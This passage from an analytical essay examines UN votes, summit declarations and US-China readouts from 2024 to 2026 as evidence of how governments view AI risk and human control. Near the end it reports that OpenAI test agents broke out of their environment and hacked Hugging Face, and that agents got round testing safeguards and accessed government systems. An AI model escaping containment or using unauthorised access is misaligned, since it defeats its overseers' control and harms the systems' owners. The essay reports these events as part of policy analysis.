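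Consensus is much rarer on weapons. In 2025 the disarmament committee put 49 of its 63 texts to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against resolution 79/239 on military AI in the Assembly. The supporters, including the United States, affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

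The follow-up resolution a year later passed by 167 to 5, and this time the United States voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The new text committed states to little. It set up informal exchanges in Geneva where they could discuss the Secretary-General's report.

The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The association, a Washington group that favours arms control, connects this objection to Donald Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. The objection is to who would make the rules, so an official could hold it while thinking that military AI was extremely dangerous, and might think the danger made American control more important.

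The votes on individual paragraphs also suggest that opponents objected to the follow-up resolution as a whole more than to any particular statement in it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that publishes UN voting records, lists separate Assembly votes on 14 of its paragraphs. None of the 14 received more than four votes against, and three received no votes against.

The United States changed presidents between the two votes. Its position also changed at the summits, where the Biden administration signed the declaration at Bletchley and the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris. The UN votes are a clearer comparison because the subject and the sponsors stayed the same.

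### The vote on AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, is the most contested of its resolutions on AI and the one most concerned with human control. It covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, which are the sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to respond and send the order. The states that supported the resolution worried that AI in these systems "could reduce human control and oversight", distort decisions and shorten the time for making them.

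In the next paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly listed malfunction, intrusion and bias as ways AI can fail, said these could produce "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible), and warned of "serious and catastrophic outcomes" such as an accidental launch. In the four numbered paragraphs that follow, it demanded that humans keep control of these systems, urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect, called for common understandings and put the subject on the agenda for 2026.

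This fear resembles the fear of losing control of AI, because people could not undo a mistaken launch. But the supporters had in mind software that misreads a radar track or an officer who trusts it too readily, and most of that is accident risk. Unlike the ministers at Seoul, they did not describe AI systems evading the people in charge.

Mexico sponsored the draft and had consulted other governments since July 2025. Mexico's delegate introduced it on 30 October, stressing that the text created no new mechanism and had no budget, and warning that inaction could lead to a "catastrophic scenario". The committee approved it the next day by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

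Governments gave the following reasons.

| State | Vote on the whole text | Reason given | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, jointly | Against | The text said too little about AI's benefits | Balance of the text |
| Russia | Against | Premature; nuclear-armed states should discuss it first | Forum |
| Pakistan | Abstained | It covered only command systems and overlooked how nuclear-armed states differ in practice and disclosure | Scope and disclosure |
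| Japan | Abstained | Risks and opportunities need balancing | Balance of the text |
| Switzerland | For, but abstained on the paragraph about AI's failures | That paragraph might overstate the risks | Size of the risk |
| Egypt | For | The risks are real and the text had become too weak | Size of the risk |

The three Western nuclear powers addressed the issue in three sentences of France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which also covered eight other drafts. They did not dispute that AI could cause a nuclear accident, and they restated their own commitment to human control. In Mexico's wording, the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems themselves, whereas the three promised it for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Their wording leaves them more room to automate parts of the network that they themselves decide are not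 critical.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani report in *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from the Singapore institute RSIS, that Russia's reason concerned the forum and that China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. They conclude that these states were guarding against new norms, since even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how a nuclear power should behave. Disclosure was also a concern, because publishing a doctrine would show rivals something about how a state's command system works. Verification was hardly a factor, since the text provides for no inspections.

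In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate made the most direct argument about the danger itself. The delegate said the resolution's paragraph on AI failures seemed to confuse general digital risks with AI-specific ones and might imply that AI errors "could directly cause nuclear incidents". Switzerland still voted for the resolution. Egypt's delegate, by contrast, regretted that the nuclear powers had "elected to turn their back" on a text that Mexico had already softened for them.

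The paragraph Switzerland disliked went to a separate vote. This is unusual evidence because it separates support for a statement about a hazard from support for what the Assembly wanted done about it. The paragraph passed in the full Assembly by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions. The resolution as a whole got 118 votes in favour, but 13 more states took part in that vote, so the paragraph's lower count may not reflect weaker support. The paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda also got 104 votes, which suggests that states were about as willing to endorse a warning of catastrophe as a scheduling decision.

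The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia requested the votes on the text, according to Reaching Critical Will. Neither they nor any other state asked for a separate vote on the preceding paragraph, about reduced human control, or on the demand that humans keep control. The four may have avoided this because a recorded vote against human control of nuclear weapons would have looked terrible.

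Of the 167 states that voted, 14 explained their votes in the committee, through 12 speakers. Burundi voted against this text, the one on military AI and another on autonomous weapons, and explained none of the three votes.

### Did the yes votes show anxiety?

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, interprets the broad support for the nuclear resolution as a sign of anxiety among member states. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* provides some independent support for this, reporting that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command systems. A government that raises a subject in its own speech has at least chosen to spend time on it.

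The vote adds little evidence of what governments believe about AI risk, because the resolution's demands apply only to the nine nuclear-armed states. Other countries can vote yes without having to do anything, and doing so pleases the large group of countries that want nuclear disarmament. All nine nuclear-armed states opposed the text or abstained, compared with fewer than a third of all voting states. The votes therefore don't distinguish frightened governments from unconcerned ones in either group.

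Other nuclear votes from the same session make the point more sharply.

| Resolution, December 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Nuclear disarmament | 114 | 44 | 19 |

All four resolutions received nearly the same number of yes votes, probably from much the same states, which would have supported a nuclear text without any mention of AI. The difference is that many states that opposed the other resolutions abstained on the AI one. Japan, for instance, voted against the resolution on the prohibition treaty but abstained on Mexico's AI resolution, while praising Mexico's efforts. American allies may have taken AI in command systems more seriously than they take disarmament resolutions in general. Or they may have been responding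 to a milder draft, which is the safer guess because Egypt complained that Mexico had given up much of its ambition.

### Estimating where states stand

Political scientists have a more careful way of making such comparisons than the older, simpler measure of how often two states vote alike. That measure can change just because the mix of resolutions changes. If France and the United States disagree on ten Middle East texts in a year and agree on the other 40, they vote together 80% of the time. If sponsors introduce 20 Middle East texts the next year, along with 40 others, agreement falls to 67% even though neither government has changed its position.

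*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), by Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, models how states vote on resolutions. Each state has a position on a line for each year, and each resolution has its own weight and two thresholds. A state's reluctance to support a resolution is its position multiplied by the weight, plus a random element for everything else. The state votes yes if its reluctance is below the lower threshold, abstains if it is between the two, and votes no if it is above the upper one. Statistical software then finds the positions, weights and thresholds that best fit the votes.

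The model uses resolutions that come back unchanged as fixed reference points for comparing one year with another. The Assembly has many of them. Myanmar told the disarmament committee in 2025 that the draft it has submitted since 1995 contained only technical updates, and the United States asked sponsors to stop bringing back "the same contentious votes every year".

Here is an invented resolution with a weight of 1 and thresholds at 0.5 and 1.7. Higher positions are closer to the United States.

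| State's position | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 31% | 45% | 24% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 19% | 79% |

If the resolution is about an AI hazard, and the government at position 1 fears that hazard enough to lower its reluctance by 0.5, its chance of voting yes rises from 31% to 50%. A calm government at position 0.5 has the same chances of voting yes, abstaining and voting no, so a single vote can't distinguish the two. Across a whole year, the many votes on the Middle East, human rights and disarmament determine the estimate of each state's position, and the effect of fear on a few AI votes can't be separated from the random element.

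Bailey and his colleagues interpret a state's position on the line as its stance toward the US-led liberal order. This is a good measure of alignment for their questions, such as whether a change of government moves a country closer to Washington, but it was not meant to measure beliefs about a hazard.

The method handles the AI votes poorly for two more reasons. Resolutions that pass by consensus contribute no data, which excludes all three civilian texts from 2024 and 2025. The vote on nuclear command also fits the model badly. In the model, reluctance can only rise or only fall along the line, but the United States and Russia, which normally sit far apart on it, both voted no, while most of the states between them voted yes or abstained. The best fit gives the vote a weight near zero, so it hardly affects any state's score.

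Estimates of how states usually align in UN votes can still serve as a baseline. If a state's alignment predicts that it will oppose a text on AI and it votes yes, something other than alignment influenced its vote, possibly fear of AI. An observer would need to see several such votes from the same state before giving them much weight, and so far there have been too few recorded votes on AI for that.

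### Autumn 2026

In the general debate of the session that opened in September 2026, the annual round of speeches by national leaders and ministers, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, the Assembly's president said in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, which is good evidence that governments think AI is important. The president's summary mentioned both the technology's potential and its risks, and many leaders spoke of it mainly as a question of governance.

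In October the UN also announced an initiative on military uses of AI, in response to what ABC News called dire concerns about the threat to humanity (*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

The session's sharpest split over civilian AI came in November, when the committee that handles economic and development questions voted on a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42 abstentions. It names Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors, which reflects diplomatic ties and is not evidence of their views on AI.

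The objections concerned the draft's content, procedure and funding, not the dangers of AI. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus, and Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because there was no secured funding for poorer countries to take part in the second Global Dialogue. Among the supporters, Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real role in setting the rules, and Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the vote showed which states wanted a digital future free of dictation by a few countries and corporations.

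One of the 13 points in Russia's 2026 draft is that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The same phrase is in the American resolution of March 2024, which every member allowed to pass. This time 57 states voted against the draft, and the full Assembly was due to vote on it in December. Few of those states are likely to have changed their minds about human rights and AI since 2024.

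## What do US-China statements since 2024 show about the two powers' fears?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI. When a statement appears in both governments' readouts of a meeting between their presidents, both were willing to defend it in public. If only one readout includes it, the other government may have disputed it, or may have agreed but preferred not to say so publicly.

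### Lima, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, and called for prudence in developing military AI.

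That evening, China's Foreign Ministry published its own account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). It repeats the sentence on nuclear weapons almost word for word but omits the risks of AI systems, AI safety and military AI. On AI in general, the two presidents in this version wanted only more international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Read alone, the account suggests that China was ready to discuss nuclear weapons but would not concede that AI is dangerous.

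Three and a half hours later the ministry published a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which restored all three missing points. In this version the presidents affirmed the need to "deal with risks of AI systems" and "make AI safer", and the sentence on military AI closely matches the American one.

The two Chinese texts probably served different purposes. The first is mostly Xi's own views, including seven lessons from the previous four years. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted how directly the Chinese readout attributed remarks to Xi and said officials might have copied parts of it from his speech. The second is a spokesperson's fuller list of what the two sides had agreed. Officials may leave a point out of one readout only because another document covers it.

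### What China had held out against

The statement on nuclear weapons took at least a year to reach. Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI, but they made no joint statement about nuclear launches. In early May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the commitment of the United States, Britain and France to leave nuclear decisions to humans.

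Later that month the two governments held their first official AI talks, in Geneva. VOVWorld's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reports that the talks are not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. The governments' accounts of the talks show that each was worried about the other's actions. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

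In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, at a Seoul summit on military AI (separate from the AI safety summit that May), about 60 of 100 countries adopted a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China did not, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement* (2024). GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that the White House had previously disclosed that China had refused to commit to limits.

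A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether and how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul. He declined to speak for China. When pressed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The record from 2024 suggests several reasons for China's reluctance, none of which is a belief that AI would make good launch decisions. One is a general dislike of nuclear talks with Washington. According to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China resisted such talks for months before the Lima agreement. China had roughly 500 warheads in 2024, compared with a US stockpile of about 3,700, and Chinese officials have long feared that negotiations would make such a disadvantage permanent. They may also have wanted to keep details of their command system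 vague, or to avoid endorsing a norm that American allies had drafted.

The wording may also have mattered, because the commitments proposed in these years differed in how much of the nuclear process they reserved for people.

| Text | What humans must control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Its own policy | Not a party |
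| Seoul pledge on military AI, September 2024 | "All actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Adopted | Did not adopt |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Voted against | Abstained |

Both governments have accepted only the narrowest commitment. Under the Lima wording, software may detect an attack, estimate its size, recommend a target and transmit the order, as long as a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the Lima requirement for human control is met, but the president could still start a war because of a software error.

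### What a promise about launches leaves open

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He presented the agreement as a basic principle on which the two countries could build.

Sullivan's comments support a sceptical reading, because a government gives up almost nothing by promising to avoid something that neither side was planning to do. The promise added nothing to the US policy of 2022. China probably gave up little as well. Xi chairs the commission that commands the Chinese armed forces and has spent years tightening his personal authority over them, so it is hard to imagine him wanting a machine to have the final say. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, which gives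 it less need for a fast automatic launch. However, American officials believe that China is moving towards launching on warning of an attack, before enemy missiles land. If they are right, Chinese commanders will have less time to think, and the promise to keep humans in control may become harder to keep.

In Lima, China mainly gave up its refusal to discuss nuclear matters with Washington. China had to be persuaded, and it is reasonable to argue that a government would not resist a meaningless sentence for months, but its resistance was mostly to the discussion itself. The concession came eleven days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and both Chinese texts stress a "smooth transition" between American administrations, so it is decent evidence that Xi wanted a stable relationship at that moment. Chinese officials also considered the sentence safe to repeat, since they put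 it in both texts, including the one that omitted everything about AI risk.

The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is poor evidence that either government fears AI will escape human control, because a government can reject automated launches for other reasons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. That system was an ordinary computer program, and a general who remembers its failure has reason enough to keep a person in charge. Other officials may not want to give up power to a machine or to another general. A government that expects AI systems to resist their operators would also reject automated launches, so the statement is consistent with nearly every view of AI.

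The more general sentence, on the need to address the risks of AI systems, is closer to a statement about AI itself. But it doesn't name a risk, although both governments had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley a year earlier. In the American readout, it directly follows a mention that the US and China had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, which were mostly about inequality, discrimination and development.

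When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

### The accounts of three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and on AI the two governments' accounts of each meeting differed.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | At first, no announcement of a dialogue on AI | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
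| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI", next exchange "by" November; a channel for SI incidents | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "AI", next exchange "in" November; a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

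The American silence in May is weak evidence of indifference to AI risk, because the two governments were writing for different people. In the title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, the White House promised deals "for American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". Talks with China about AI had little to offer those readers, and could also have seemed at odds with the administration's other messages that spring. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

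China had reasons to publicise the dialogue that had little to do with fear. A regular dialogue presents China as America's equal in AI and gives Chinese officials a place to argue against American chip restrictions. Consistent with these motives, China described the dialogue after the September summit as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). A government worried mainly about catastrophe would more likely have described it as a way to prevent one.

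By September the American attitude had changed, and the White House announced the results on the Friday, a day before the Chinese government did. The talks in New York on Sunday and Monday may help explain why. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid exchanges on AI between the two teams during economic and trade consultations. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

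Economic officials led these talks, so promises about AI safety can be one item in a trade bargain. Security officials and diplomats had represented the United States in Geneva, but in 2026 the main American voice on AI talks with China has been Treasury Secretary Bessent, who also negotiates tariffs with Beijing. The September list combined AI safety promises with tariff cuts and American coal exports, and either side may have accepted the promises to help secure something it wanted more.

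The American choice of words could also mislead readers. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI, including customer-service chatbots, but researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, the kind of system that people who worry about loss of control usually have in mind. Readers who assume the researchers' meaning could take a dialogue on the risks of "Super Intelligence" as an admission that such systems are coming and may be dangerous. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, put the term in quotation marks, while Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, treated the new name as something both leaders had adopted. A search of government documents for "superintelligence" would now find a sharp rise in 2026, mostly because of the change in vocabulary.

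### What a channel for incidents implies

The incident channel is more informative than the dialogue, because governments usually set up a warning line when they can imagine a particular kind of trouble. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American power company's computers without being told to. Without a warning, officials in Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. A quick message from Beijing could prevent that, if the Americans believed it.

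Bessent gave roughly this reason in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The last phrase is the closest any American official came to naming loss of control when describing the talks, though Bessent could also have meant that people should check what AI systems tell them.

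ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026) that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on communications in a military crisis. Both agreements are consistent with a fear of accidental escalation, which officials can have even if they think AI systems are ordinary machines that sometimes go wrong.

Neither government has given up much for the channel so far. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. That would change with the first use, because a government that reports a serious incident has to admit that one of its companies, or its own military, lost control of a system, and it may reveal what that system can do. An alert that embarrassed the sender would be a costly signal of the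 kind Fearon described, but no public account shows that either government has sent one.

A working communication line also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk.

### Shenzhen: did China confirm the American claim?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. That Monday, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

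Bessent described the agreement on military AI to CNBC the day after the meeting. In the longer quotation that AsiaOne carried, he gave two versions of it, saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

The two formulas differ greatly. If the agreement covers any military decision, both countries are already breaking it, because their navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, faster than a sailor could react. If it covers only major operations, neither has to change anything, since no government is known to let software start a war. The second meaning is much more likely, and it makes the promise about as easy to keep as the one in Lima.

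In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's "safety risks" and to keep AI "under human control". His call covers AI of every kind and does not mention military decisions. Xinhua presented it as something Xi urged, but in the same report used "the two sides agreed" for a plan on the wider relationship.

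Xinhua therefore did not confirm what Bessent reported. This is only weak evidence that Beijing disagreed, because at Lima the Chinese government published its fuller list of AI points in a second document. Beijing has little reason to oppose a rule that a human must approve a major military operation, so it may well have agreed at the meeting. But Bessent may also have presented a general remark by Xi about human control as a specific agreement on military AI. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

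Other claims about Shenzhen are weaker still. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reported that Trump said he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence but had not discussed a specific definition. If that is right, the two presidents discussed a subject that one of them had renamed, and neither explained what he meant by it.

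### Did the November dialogue happen?

There seems to be no public report that the two governments held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The talks were still "due" on the 17th, two days before the presidents met, and Xinhua's report on the presidents' meeting does not mention one. Officials may still have met, since governments don't announce every working meeting.

The two governments may also have counted the Shenzhen summit itself as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported before the summit that the Shenzhen dialogue on superintelligence would include sharing testing methods and setting up an alert channel. But both September texts had promised only an "exchange", or a "round" in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), without stating who would attend or what it would produce, so a conversation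 between the presidents could satisfy that promise.

The promise is worded so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether the two governments met its deadline, which weakens it as evidence. A missed deadline would be informative, because a government that feared AI would try harder to meet it than one that didn't. A published agenda and a list of the officials who attended would have shown more about how seriously each government took the subject than either September announcement did.

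### Xi's words abroad and at home

Chinese officials called for human control of AI at Bletchley in 2023, and Xi repeated the call to foreign audiences in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen two months later. China may use this language only with foreigners, since it makes the country look responsible without requiring it to give anything up. If so, the language should be rare in texts that Chinese officials write for each other and for Chinese companies.

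In September 2021, a committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms requiring that people be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. The idea brought China no diplomatic credit then, two years before the Bletchley summit. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that lists a future risk of AI systems acquiring resources on their own, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. One day later, other governments in Seoul adopted a pledge on military AI that China declined. That refusal is therefore a bad guide to what Chinese specialists were worried about that month.

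Higher-level texts are less explicit. In April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to more than human control over AI. It is also part of a stock phrase for technology that China makes itself so that no foreign supplier can cut it off. And the Party wants control over what chatbots say, so it requires them to pass a security assessment before release that largely tests whether their answers are politically acceptable. A Chinese official who calls for controllable AI may therefore be thinking about American chip makers or censorship.

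In August 2025, however, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal that AI agents and similar products should reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan mentions the risks of opaque and unreliable models, but a government that thought agents likely to escape control would hardly try to put them almost everywhere. Presumably its planners think that engineers can keep today's agents under control or that China must not fall behind, or they did not consider loss of control when setting the targets.

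Chinese officials also don't always raise AI risk abroad when they have the chance. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent. In the remarks reported by Phoenix Television, in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), Xie offered more cooperation on trade, technology and culture, while Bessent talked about AI risks and alert channels. In China, by contrast, the business magazine Caixin put the incident channel, one of eight agreed points, in the headline of its report on the September summit, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). An editor chose that headline to interest readers, so it shows little about the government, but Beijing evidently did not hide the subject at home.

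Chinese officials use Xi's words on human control both at home and abroad, and some domestic documents describe loss of control more plainly than anything Xi has told Trump. This makes it likely that parts of the Chinese state take the danger seriously. It is much harder to judge whether Xi himself thinks loss of control is probable, because he, like Wu at Bletchley, makes demands without estimating the danger.

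### Trump's summit language and his talk of winning

Trump's statements fail the same test more clearly. In July 2025 he told an American audience that the United States had started the AI race and was "going to win it". ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported during the September summit that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. On the same visit, the White House promised a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for incidents, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

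The American warnings in 2026 come mostly from Bessent, and he too adjusts his message to his audience. Speaking in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes engagement with China, he emphasised shared risks. On CNBC, to an audience of investors, he presented the Shenzhen agreement as one of the trip's major achievements but also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He considered that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

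This remark is probably better evidence of the administration's fears than the agreement is. Cyberattacks with Chinese models are misuse, and keeping ahead is a sensible response to misuse by a rival. But keeping ahead does not stop an American developer from losing control of its own system, and it could make that more likely if companies hurry. A government can still fear both misuse and loss of control. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable might want the most careful country to build it first, and might believe that country is the United States.

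Other American texts for domestic readers express more worry about AI than Trump's speeches do. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but it acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how frontier models work inside and calls for research on controlling them. In December 2024, under Biden, Congress passed a law with votes from both parties that made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The law is better evidence than the readout for the American half of the Lima statement, because legislators had no diplomatic reason to please China.

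Trump's own speeches conflict with the summit texts, and the speeches are more likely to reflect what he thinks. He has repeated their message for longer, he delivers them himself, and few of his supporters would punish him for sounding more cautious. The officials who wrote the September text may be more worried than he is, but he makes the final decisions on AI policy, so their worry affects what the United States does only as far as he allows.

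## Did governments change their wording after the AI incidents of 2026?

If declarations reflect what governments believe, they should become more alarming as evidence of danger grows. More evidence emerged in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. AI agents had also breached government systems. The July incident was closer to loss of control than to misuse, since it began inside a developer's own test.

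A change in wording can mislead, though. A text may be sharper only because different governments wrote it, or because they chose a more frightening phrase for a danger they had already described. Governments may also have changed their language in the same months for reasons unrelated to the incidents. Unchanged wording is hard to interpret too, because a government may already have been using its strongest language.

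### What 20 countries wrote in September

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its first supporters were 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). One more country had joined by the next day.

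The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They didn't name OpenAI or any other company. They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks.

They then made three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, tell each other about serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help. UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.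 Verification is the most intrusive of these functions because it could mean inspectors, but the leaders asked states only to explore it.

| Text | What governments wrote about AI evading control | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | Risks "may arise" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Models that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves | Severe risks "could be posed" |
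| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Systems that got round safeguards and into real computers | It has happened |
| Paris, November 2026 | "Loss of control", and "AI control incidents" | A risk to evaluate and incidents to report |

The main change is that the 2023 and 2024 texts described what AI might do, while the Call described what it had done. Governments did not describe the danger in more detail, because the Seoul ministers had already listed deception and autonomous replication two years before the July incident. The texts from the two summits in between left the subject out, even though Britain's testing institute was finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control were improving.

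Half of the Call's first 20 countries had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names, so part of the difference between the two texts comes from their different signatories. The ten that had endorsed it were Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Australia, Kenya, Spain, Türkiye and the Emirates had the same leaders in both years, so a change of leader can't explain why they accepted stronger language. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also had a domestic reason to accept it. Two days after the launch, he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

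The Future of Life Institute's response is a rough outside check on whether the text was really stronger, because the institute had opposed the vague Paris statement of 2025. Its policy director welcomed the Call's proposal for an international institution as an excellent first step (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*), although he wanted binding oversight.

### Fifteen members and no common text

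The UN Security Council met on 23 September, with France in the chair. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this as its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

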